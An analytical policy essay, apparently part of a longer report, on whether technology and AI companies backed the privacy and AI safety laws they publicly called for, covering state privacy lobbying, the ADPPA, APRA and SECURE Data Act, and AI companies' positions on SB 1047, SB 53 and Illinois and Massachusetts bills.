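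In late 2019, a lawyer for technology companies in California called Utah state senator Kirk Cullimore, described how burdensome clients found California's privacy law, and sent some language for a simpler one, which Cullimore introduced. Over the next two legislative sessions, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had 23 registered lobbyists in Utah, 13 of whom had never registered there before. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition helped Cullimore revise the text, and the governor signed the bill in March 2022.

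A handful of the largest technology, retail and advertising companies created the coalition as a nonprofit, and it works on privacy bills across the country. In Hawaii it asked legislators to reject a privacy bill because it departed too far from Virginia's law. TechNet urged Vermont to learn from Virginia instead of California, and the Internet Association asked Minnesota to "mirror" the Virginia law. By this stage, the associations were opposing some bills mainly because Virginia's more lenient law was available as an alternative.

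### How large was the state campaign?

The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, tried twice to measure the campaign. For the first attempt, *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021), its reporters reviewed legislation, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states. They found 14 states with bills built on Virginia's framework or something weaker.

For the second, in May 2022, Feathers and Ng reviewed testimony, public comments and lobbying records in all 31 states that had considered consumer privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TechNet or the State Privacy and Security Coalition while the bills were pending. Many had registered for the first time within weeks of a privacy bill's introduction. Seventy-five had ties to one California firm, Politicom Law. TechNet had testified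 or sent written comments in at least ten states, more than any other organization.

The figure of 445 may be too low or too high. Feathers and Ng think it is probably too low, because several states lacked up-to-date records. But many states do not make lobbyists name the bills they work on, so some of the 445 may have worked on taxes or labor law instead. Colorado does require this, so its smaller count is better evidence. There, 15 lobbyists for the five companies reported trying to influence the 2021 privacy bill. Heavy lobbying does not always produce a weak law, however. Kaminski praised Colorado's statute for banning manipulative consent screens and for letting the attorney general write further rules.

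Counting lobbyists also misses people who influence a bill without lobbying. Marsden said he had relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, for "neutral answering of questions" while drafting. More than 75 percent of the funders on its supporters page were technology companies. The forum replied that donors don't set its agenda and that large technology companies provide only a small share of its money. It would not say who gave the two donations that made up 66 percent of its grant and contribution revenue in 2020. Kaminski thought it was inaccurate to imply that the forum's senior counsel spoke for the industry.

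### Local opponents in Vermont and elsewhere

In Vermont, a national group called the State Privacy and Security Coalition coordinated with the state's Chamber of Commerce, Retail and Grocers Association and Ski Areas Association to oppose strong privacy bills, according to Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws*. Color of Change, a civil rights group, wrote this account to help pass a strict bill in Massachusetts, so it is not a neutral source. But lawmakers in other states describe similar experiences, and Philip Morris also worked through local businesses to oppose ingredient disclosure in the 1990s.

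Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, introduced a stronger privacy bill than the industry's model bill. Fitzgerald quotes a 2024 hearing in which Westerfield said the state's Chamber of Commerce had lobbied against his bill, informed by coalition companies such as Amazon and AT&T. "You had a lot of people demanding that my bill not advance," he said. A Maine legislator said Facebook, Google and Amazon very rarely contacted lawmakers directly, because TechNet or the coalition did it for them.

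Local businesses may have had honest worries about the bill. A grocer with a loyalty program collects personal data, so a right to sue would expose both the grocer and Google to lawsuits. The coalition supplied the organization, and it made opposition by large technology companies look like it came from Vermont's shops and ski resorts. Color of Change reports that no state besides California lets individuals sue under its general privacy law, and California allows it only for data breaches.

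### The companies' replies

Google and Facebook distanced themselves from their associations. Google told Feathers and Ng that sponsoring an organization "doesn’t mean we endorse that organization’s entire agenda", which leaves open what Google thought of a given bill. Apple and Microsoft sent a clearer signal by quitting the State Privacy and Security Coalition because they did not support its efforts to weaken privacy laws, Brookman told The Register. Amazon faced the most serious accusation. Reuters found that the company had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Amazon called the premise flawed and said the reporters had relied on "early, incomplete drafts of documents".

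Companies can better answer the charge that they oppose every concrete bill by pointing to Virginia and Utah, where they supported privacy bills that became law. Under the three conditions for the pattern, Amazon's work in Virginia plainly counts as effort for a bill that could pass. The companies that backed these laws therefore do not fit the pattern, at least in the states, although they wanted privacy laws only if the laws were lenient.

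The companies also reply that differing state laws impose costs, especially on small firms. Andrew Kingman, the coalition's spokesman, said that businesses "need predictability and stability" to protect privacy properly. Color of Change answers that the industry created this patchwork of laws itself by promoting weak ones. That answer isn't very convincing, because twenty states copying Virginia's law would differ less than twenty states each writing their own. Fitzgerald herself says that most states already operate under a common framework, though if she is right, state laws also differ less than the companies claim.

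Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov discovered that lobbyists were pressing his state to adopt Utah's model while accepting Connecticut's stronger model in Maryland. He called it a "state-by-state effort to get the lowest common denominator concept through". A company that mainly wanted uniform rules would have asked for the same text in both states. The companies could reply that they seek the best terms each legislature will give, as lobbyists ordinarily do, but that would mean uniformity was not their first priority. Neither state gave them what they wanted. Montana passed a relatively strong law, and Maryland's 2024 law banned the sale of sensitive data.

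### The first federal bill with a real chance

In June 2022, leaders of both parties in Congress released a draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). The draft was a compromise on the two questions that had stopped earlier bills: whether federal law should override state privacy laws (preemption), and whether individuals should be able to sue companies for violations.

The bill would have given businesses federal preemption of state privacy laws. It would have displaced the comprehensive laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). It exempted sixteen categories of state law and several named statutes, including Illinois's law on biometric data such as face scans.

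Consumer groups got a limited private right of action, which would have started two years after enactment. Before suing, people would have had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general, and in some cases give the company a chance to fix the problem. The bill also limited data collection to what a company reasonably needed to provide a service or to serve one of seventeen listed purposes, and it banned targeted advertising to anyone under 17.

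Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote to congressional leaders offering "strong support" for the draft federal privacy bill, according to IAPP's *Apple on board with federal privacy discussion draft* (2022). Several trade associations also welcomed it, in statements included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. TechNet said it was "more hopeful than we have been in years" that a bill would reach the president. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the draft "welcome and tangible progress".

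The same associations had serious objections to the draft. ITI told Congress that it would "prevent the ad-supported internet business model from continuing", according to Next TV's *Privacy Bill Draft Would End Ad-Supported Internet Model*. ITI said this within days of Cook's letter, although Apple was a member. The difference makes commercial sense because Apple earns most of its money from devices, while Google and Meta depend on advertising. IBM asked lawmakers to remove the private right of action.

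The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was the most hostile to the bill. In a draft letter, it called the bill "unworkable" and said Congress should reject it, but then backed away from outright rejection, according to IAPP's *US Chamber dismisses federal privacy discussion draft* (2022). The Chamber continued to ask for a national privacy law. It said that none of the five state laws then in existence had a private right of action for privacy, which is true only if California's right to sue over data breaches is excluded.

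TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and SIIA, which represents software and information companies, sent congressional leaders a letter describing what might satisfy the three associations. They asked Congress to preempt any state law that created "qualitatively equivalent rights or duties". If the bill had to include private lawsuits, they wanted limits on class actions and a requirement that the person suing had suffered substantial, specific and tangible harm. This looks like bargaining, because they accepted private lawsuits in principle, while the Chamber rejected them in any form. But they spoke only of "a path forward", whereas Anthropic later promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made its amendments.

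Some of this criticism came from outside the companies. *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, welcomed the bipartisan draft but found that it did not adequately address preemption or private lawsuits.

A House committee approved an amended version on July 20 by 53 votes to 2. CCIA (2022) still objected that the preemption clause would let states enact their own privacy laws. The bill never reached the House floor, but the industry was not mainly responsible for that. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, opposed the bill because it preempted too much. She said it did not guarantee "the same essential consumer protections" as her state's laws, quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Recently Amended Draft Federal Privacy Legislation Continues to Receive Support & Criticism* (2022). Senator Maria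 Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would have handled the bill, thought its enforcement was too weak.

In December, Pelosi and the rest of California's delegation were still blocking the bill, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA and a "coordinated effort" not to mention the elephant*. Axios' *Online privacy bill faces daunting roadblocks* (2022) lists company lobbying over details among the causes of the delay. But the Speaker's opposition would probably have stopped the bill even if every technology company had supported it.

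### Privacy instead of antitrust

During the same months, the largest companies were fighting a bill they feared more, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the market power of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. In April 2022, two industry groups held lobbying days in Washington to oppose antitrust bills and promote a federal privacy law, according to The Star's *Big Tech to US Congress*. In September, The App Association (2022) told Congress it should pursue a privacy framework "to the exclusion of antitrust proposals".

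Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) reported that by then the four companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 while they tried to derail the antitrust bill. That sum overstates what they spent on the bill because the companies lobby on many subjects.

Critics saw the call for privacy law as a distraction from antitrust, and the timing supports them. Congress had little time left before the midterm elections, and work on privacy would leave less of it for antitrust. The App Association told Congress to take up privacy instead of the antitrust bills, arguing that those bills would weaken privacy and security protections. That concern is plausible, since forcing a company to open its systems to competitors can expose its users' data. But it is a reason to oppose or amend the antitrust bills, not to take up privacy in their place. A company that wanted to distract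 Congress from antitrust would have gained from promoting the ADPPA whether or not it expected the bill to pass.

### The second attempt

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It resembled the ADPPA and would have limited data collection, let individuals sue, and replaced the states' comprehensive privacy laws with a national standard.

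Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the bill "a good deal" and said Microsoft supported the sponsors' efforts to pass a comprehensive law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying*. Salesforce, a business software company, called it "critical progress". The associations were more careful. ITI said it looked forward to "reviewing the bill", and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics makers and other technology firms, said it "appreciates this bipartisan, bicameral effort".

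Within two months, several associations had turned against the bill. In May, TechNet (2024) urged House members to oppose it unless it changed substantially. It complained that an exception for health privacy would preserve a Washington State law on health data, and that the bill kept several state rights to sue while adding a federal one. Tech Brew's *Tech sector sounds alarm bells over comprehensive data privacy bill* (2024) reports that 22 trade groups, writing as United for Privacy, told the House committee on June 10 that the bill did not go far enough in overriding state laws. The signers included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association. They said they agreed with the bill's goal of a uniform standard. MediaPost's *Congress Urged To Revise Privacy Proposal, Completely Override State Laws* notes that the bill also appeared to require an opt-out from behavioral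 advertising, which many of the groups' members sell.

The associations' positions were consistent, but their emphasis changed. In April the Consumer Technology Association had already said it wanted a standard that "preempts state laws", and in June it objected that the draft's standard preempted too few. The associations talked about the goal when the draft appeared and its sponsors wanted praise, then turned to the draft's faults once the committee was working on the text.

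By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 55 other organizations opposed preemption. They told Congress that a preemptive law would leave millions of people with fewer rights, according to Snow (2024) in *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground*. The bill died in committee that September.

Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, compares the technology industry's approach with the tobacco companies' campaign against indoor smoking laws. By 1995, 17 states had passed what the tobacco industry considered model laws. The industry then complained that local smoking rules formed a confusing patchwork and asked for preemption. The sequence resembles what happened with privacy, but the evidence for a plan is much weaker. Internal documents show what the tobacco companies intended, whereas most of what is public about the technology companies' campaign comes from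 lobbying records and lawmakers' recollections.

### A federal bill on the industry's terms

The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) would give the associations nearly everything they asked for in 2022 and 2024. Fitzgerald described its terms in early June 2026, when she testified against it before the House subcommittee considering it. The bill would preempt state laws "relating to" its provisions, about the broadest wording Congress can choose. It would create no private right of action. The FTC and state attorneys general would have to notify a company of a violation and allow 45 days to fix it before taking any action.

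People would gain the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of some uses. But a company could collect data for any purpose it disclosed in its privacy policy. Fitzgerald describes the result as a national ceiling on privacy protection, set below the weakest state law.

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Broad, with sixteen categories of exceptions and several named laws | Broad, with exceptions that include health privacy laws | Any state law "relating to" the bill |
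| Private lawsuits | Yes, after two years | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Passed committee 53–2, no House vote | Died in committee | Before a House subcommittee in June 2026 |

The state campaign helped make this bill possible. By 2026, 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws, many similar to Virginia's. The bill's supporters could therefore say it followed a "successful model" from red, blue and purple states. Fitzgerald replies that those laws spread because of lobbying, and that consumer groups opposed them at the time.

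The bill would require companies to get verified parental consent before processing any teenager's data, a rule that Fitzgerald herself calls practically unworkable.

### Did the companies back preemption when Congress offered it?

Apple supported the ADPPA draft, and Microsoft and Salesforce welcomed APRA, although both bills would have let consumers sue. None of the three depends on advertising as Google and Meta do, so strict data rules would probably have cost them less. Their support still shows that a large technology company could accept a privacy bill that included a right to sue.

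In 2018 the companies had told Moran that they would support a law preempting "inconsistent" state privacy laws. Both bills would have replaced every comprehensive state law with one national standard, but the big associations did not accept them and held out for fewer exceptions and for narrower lawsuits or none. The exceptions mattered to them because they included the most expensive state law, Illinois's biometric law. Facebook had paid $650 million to settle a case under that law, and a federal law that left it in place would not have protected the company from another such case.

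Large technology companies mostly let their associations speak for them on these bills, as the Center for American Progress told a House working group on privacy in 2025, so it is difficult to say what Google, Amazon or Meta would have accepted. Meta's case is the most awkward, because Zuckerberg asked in 2019 for a law like the GDPR, with sanctions, and in 2024 TechNet, which counts Meta as a member, urged Congress to oppose APRA, which would have limited data collection and punished violations. Meta could answer that Zuckerberg had also asked for rules that do not vary by state, and that APRA would have left some of that variation in place.

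EPIC disliked preemption but supported both the ADPPA and APRA because it judged their rules to be stronger than most state laws. It compromised to get a national law, and most of the associations would not. Their refusal does not show that their objections were pretexts, because neither bill fully met those objections and so nobody found out whether the opposition would have ended. But it does suggest that uniform rules mattered less to the associations than they said, since they turned down a large measure of uniformity when it came with strict rules and lawsuits.

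If the associations support the SECURE Data Act, that would not show that their objections were in good faith, because a company that only wanted a weak law would support it just as readily. To distinguish companies that want a single national rule from those that want a lenient one, a bill would have to combine complete preemption with strict duties and real enforcement, and none of the three bills did.

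## How did AI companies act on AI safety bills after asking for regulation?

AI companies started asking for regulation in 2023, and by 2024 states were writing bills that would bind them. The companies' conduct is easier to judge here than on privacy because they often took positions under their own names, and those positions differed. Anthropic has backed the main state safety bills, OpenAI opposed the strictest ones but supported others, and Google has said less in public.

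| Company | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AB 3211 on AI labels, after amendments; two Illinois bills, one requiring safety audits and one limiting liability; the federal Kids Online Safety Act | SB 1047; the Massachusetts evaluation requirement |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, cautiously and after amendments; SB 53; the Illinois audit bill; the Massachusetts evaluation requirement | The ten-year bar on state AI laws |
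| Google | State chatbot bills that it helped write | The Massachusetts evaluation requirement |

### Altman's licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the license of a developer that failed to meet its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Few general endorsements of regulation go as far as proposing an agency that could stop a company from releasing its main product. But Altman was not endorsing a bill, so his proposal did not commit OpenAI to anything.

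The European Union's AI Act, then still a bill, put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, and in 2022 lawmakers were debating whether that category should include general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's. OpenAI lobbied officials that year to keep those systems out, Time magazine reported in June 2023, citing European Commission documents. Altman also applied some public pressure, saying in London about a week after his Senate testimony that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that gave general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties.

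These positions don't flatly contradict each other. Altman wanted licenses for the most capable systems, while OpenAI told EU officials that a model like GPT-3 was high-risk only in some uses. Still, OpenAI asked for stricter rules where there was no bill than where one was close to passing. In Europe, it seems to have been negotiating the law's terms rather than trying to block it.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, and someone who favors a light licensing scheme could reject a heavy one. But a license is a form of prior approval, so Altman had either changed his mind since 2023 or never firmly supported licensing.

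### SB 1047: the same text, opposite conclusions

California lawmakers considered SB 1047 between those two hearings. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a letter about the bill on August 21, 2024, after lawmakers had amended it.

Jason Kwon argued in a letter for OpenAI that rules about chemical, biological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies, which have the expertise to manage them. He wrote that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists if they built their own teams, but he saw a role for states in matters such as hiring bias and deepfakes.

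Scott Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the attorney general's enforcement role and a proposed Board of Frontier Models only because they were state bodies. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted it would. He also pointed out that moving out of California would not help a company, because the bill covered any developer doing business there. A developer could still have withheld its models from the state, as Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned.

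Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous, as quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic had asked for specific changes and moved toward supporting the bill after getting several of them. OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance stayed opposed.

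Some people outside the companies also remained opposed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a commentary sympathetic to OpenAI, notes that eight Democratic members of Congress urged a veto. It argues that the bill would have made developers liable under "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". OpenAI could have made this criticism of the bill's content in its own letter. Newsom vetoed the bill.

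### Amodei's account of the talks

In early December 2026, Amodei gave his account of what happened behind those letters in a reply on X to an advocate of strict AI rules who had criticized Anthropic's record. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report by the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), includes a full Chinese translation of the reply.

Amodei says Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral on it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. The big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than legislation in general, so Amodei tried to find a compromise. He says he spent many hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns, sketching alternative structures for it and writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

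Anthropic then tried to get the rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and Amodei thinks the effort almost succeeded. But the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic would not concede more because it no longer thought a weaker bill would be worth supporting. Amodei says he also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. He says one investor had made threats, which he compares to the mafia's, to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely.

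This account is one participant's memory of private talks, written two years later in defense of his own company, and he does not name the other companies. The public letters support the outline, since Anthropic asked for changes and then shifted its position. Nothing public supports the claim that the industry nearly softened its opposition. If the claim is true, some companies objected to the bill's terms rather than to any state law. That would count in their favor, because further changes to the bill might have won them over.

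The account also describes Anthropic's amendments as an attempt to save the bill, though critics at the time thought they weakened it. Both could be true, since the amendments narrowed the bill and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

### Asking Washington to override the states

In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares what the companies submitted. OpenAI, which had called loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, now wanted a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would preempt state laws. Companies that joined would get government contracts and warnings about security threats, and the government could test their models. OpenAI suggested "glide paths" to government contracts as an incentive to join (Fortune, 2025).

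Most leading companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to such tests under President Biden. OpenAI was therefore offering little new in exchange for an exemption from state AI laws.

Google also asked for preemption, but Meyer reports that it was open to federal legislation. It wanted that legislation to cover particular uses of AI and not to hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools. Many of the duties would then fall on businesses using AI, not on Google as a developer. Anthropic asked for a strong federal role in evaluating models for security risks.

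Two months later the House passed a budget bill that went further than OpenAI's request. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, without adding federal safety rules in their place. The Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (2025) wrote to the state's members of Congress in "strong opposition".

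Amodei opposed the bar too. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his argument that ten years was far too long given the pace of AI, and that the bar could leave regulators with no active oversight. He wanted Congress to make developers of the most capable models publish how they test them, reduce risks and decide on a release. Anthropic already published this information under its own policy, so the rule would have required little change from it. Dickinson's warning about companies that propose their own practices as standards applies here, although publishing such documents would not especially burden a rival of similar size.

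On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year bar. OpenAI's March submission helped make the case for overriding the states, but it should not count as support for the bar, because OpenAI had tied preemption to a federal scheme, however weak. A later attempt to put preemption into a defense bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

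### SB 53 and the August letter

On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had either signed the code of practice under the EU AI Act or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

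The code of practice, which OpenAI had just said it would sign, helps companies comply with a binding European law, whereas a CAISI agreement is voluntary. Under Lehane's wording, a company would qualify "when they sign onto" the code, whether or not it later complied, so California's attorney general would have had little left to enforce.

If, as Lehane wrote, the European code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering, his complaint about duplication is reasonable, but California's rules would also have added little to OpenAI's costs. OpenAI (2025) gave a broader reason in its public summary, warning that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation. It also asked California to spare small developers. SB 53 already had a revenue threshold for that purpose, although Lawfare reports that startups dispute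 whether such thresholds protect them.

In September Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it preferred federal rules. It wrote that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level" but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". A preference for federal rules therefore does not by itself explain OpenAI's resistance.

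Newsom signed SB 53 that month. Some safety advocates thought the bill had been weakened. Amodei replied in his December 2026 post that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version and that Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. This part of his account fits the Assembly committee's September 2025 lists of opponents, which named trade associations but no individual developers.

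Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, says OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Calvin is a party to the dispute, since Encode has fought with OpenAI over SB 53. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had particular success shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Newsom's spokesperson called any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions "a slap in the face" to the people who helped write the law.

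### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In 2026 OpenAI began promoting state safety laws it favored. Under this strategy, which Lehane calls reverse federalism, large states copy one another's laws until they add up to a national standard. His explanation to Politico sounds like hedging. He said California and similar states were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would write.

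Lehane modeled the plan on the technology industry's privacy campaign, according to Politico. Privacy advocates remember that campaign as a way of spreading weak laws, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong ones.

OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that went beyond the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire independent auditors. Illinois enacted it that summer. Calvin had expected OpenAI to fight the audit requirement and said he was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement. He called OpenAI's earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard", but thought its support for the Illinois bill looked like a deliberate change of approach.

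OpenAI supported the Illinois law before it passed, and the law places a binding duty on the company. This is the best evidence that OpenAI does not fit the pattern of endorsing regulation and opposing every bill. However, the law's audit only checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures, so a developer with lax guidelines could pass.

OpenAI's support for another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is much weaker evidence. The bill would protect developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause a catastrophe, including one that kills or seriously injures 100 or more people, PPC Land reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said that approaches like this focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm" while keeping the technology available. Although the bill would itself add a state law, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against a "patchwork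 of inconsistent state requirements" when she testified for it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has also helped write state chatbot safety bills while pushing for loopholes, as technology companies tried to exempt some of their key products. This looks similar to Amazon's role in Virginia's privacy law.

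### When the alternative to a law was not freedom

In June 2026 some executives found that having no federal law left their companies open to improvised oversight. The administration had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's newest model. Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

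Anthropic, at least, had not asked for deregulation. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had spent 2025 arguing for a federal transparency rule and against the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws. The article's headline is therefore too broad in suggesting that the industry paid for deregulation and then regretted it.

Writing for OpenAI on July 15, Lehane complained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework. He wrote that neither "an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws" would work. He asked Congress to put federal experts in charge of testing the most advanced models, and to require independent audits, incident reports, strong security and protection for whistleblowers.

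This is very different from the voluntary scheme of March 2025. Self-interest is an obvious explanation for the change, though the change may still be sincere. In the earlier example of a company choosing between laws, having no law did the company no harm. That no longer holds when officials can restrict a model without a statute, so a predictable law becomes more valuable even to a company that dislikes regulation.

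Lehane also called a federal draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward" and wrote that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. The draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject that part, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) from Senator Michael Moore's office. OpenAI was more willing to overlook flaws in this draft, which would displace state laws, than in the Massachusetts bill.

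### The Massachusetts evaluation requirement

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill on July 23, 2026. Besides housing money and rules for electric scooters, it contains what would be the strictest AI safety law of any state. The AI provisions apply to "large frontier developers". An amendment by Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require three things of them:

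- They must publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and update it at least every 180 days.
- Once a year, an independent auditor must check whether they comply with most of the law's other safety rules.
- At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator must assess the dangers of the models themselves.

Catastrophic risks here mean events that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could question the company. It would also judge how far the models can automate AI research and decide whether it agrees with the company's own risk report. A public version of its findings would have to follow within 30 days. Developers could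 require evaluators to read sensitive material on site and could redact the public version.

The 120-day evaluation is the main difference from Illinois. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules, while a Massachusetts evaluator could conclude that the rules were inadequate, but the state could not use that conclusion to halt development. If no other funding exists, the developer may pay the evaluator at market rates, which could make evaluators reluctant to upset their clients. To limit this, the amendment forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose their funding.

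Ryan reported that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS, citing The Information. PYMNTS gives OpenAI's reasons but not Google's.

In July, the trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) had opposed an earlier version that required only the annual audit. Six days later they sent much the same letter against a similar House amendment. CCIA's members include Google, but the letters do not show what Google itself thought.

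| Objection | Raised by | How the Senate text answers it |
|---|---|---|
| No recognized standards or qualified auditors exist yet | CCIA and SIIA | Partly. The attorney general must publish standards for evaluators, but has a year to do it |
| Audits would burden startups | CCIA and SIIA | Mostly. The audit duty falls only on large frontier developers |
| Reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks | OpenAI | Largely. The amendment does not make a release wait for a review |
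| States should adopt one standard, in line with Illinois | OpenAI | No. The 120-day evaluations go beyond Illinois |
| Technical reviews need federal experts with access to classified systems | OpenAI | Partly. Private evaluators would do the work, but the text gives them no classified access |

The associations' first objection is the strongest, because companies could have to hire evaluators before anyone had published standards for them. Under the amendment, audits and evaluations could start as early as January 1, 2027, but the attorney general's plan for evaluators is not due until a year after the act takes effect. People outside the industry also see difficulties. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

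The associations asked Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. A later start date would meet most of that concern and keep the requirement. Their point about startups is much weaker, since their letters say that the duty applies to "a large frontier developer". The House amendment defined that as a company with more than $500 million in AI revenue (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment #166 to H5562*).

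OpenAI's objections are harder to dismiss entirely. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. At least three evaluations a year would take up the time of the staff who know the models best, which could delay a release even though the law does not require a delay. But an annual check would miss a lot because companies release new models every few months.

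The argument for consistency is less persuasive. Fowler said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." Yet OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which had departed from California and New York by adding audits. Other states could also achieve consistency by copying Massachusetts. OpenAI evidently cares about what the common standard contains as well as whether there is one, as did the privacy lobbyists who pressed different models on Montana and Maryland.

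In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI's policy executives made a counteroffer, a requirement similar to Illinois's annual audits. This was an improvement on the company's SB 1047 letter, which offered California nothing. OpenAI also differed from the associations, which opposed even an annual audit. If lawmakers replaced the evaluations with Illinois-style audits, OpenAI's response would show whether the offer was serious.

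### September's calls for regulation

Within weeks of those letters, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of the AI developer xAI were calling for more government oversight. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), President Trump led the opposition to their calls, and Congress was in no hurry to act. At the time, Amodei's company was supporting the strictest state bill available, which Altman's company opposed.

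OpenAI could fairly answer that it had asked for federal testing and had never promised to support every state's version. Its position in September was consistent with Lehane's July article. But a company risks little by calling for federal rules when the president opposes them, and the call can make a state bill look unnecessary. Barry Finegold, the Massachusetts senator who sponsored the AI provisions, agrees that regulation should be a federal priority but says states should step in with safeguards, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026).

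*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the final text fully overrides state laws and imposes strict duties, it will test the companies directly in a way that none of the federal privacy bills did.

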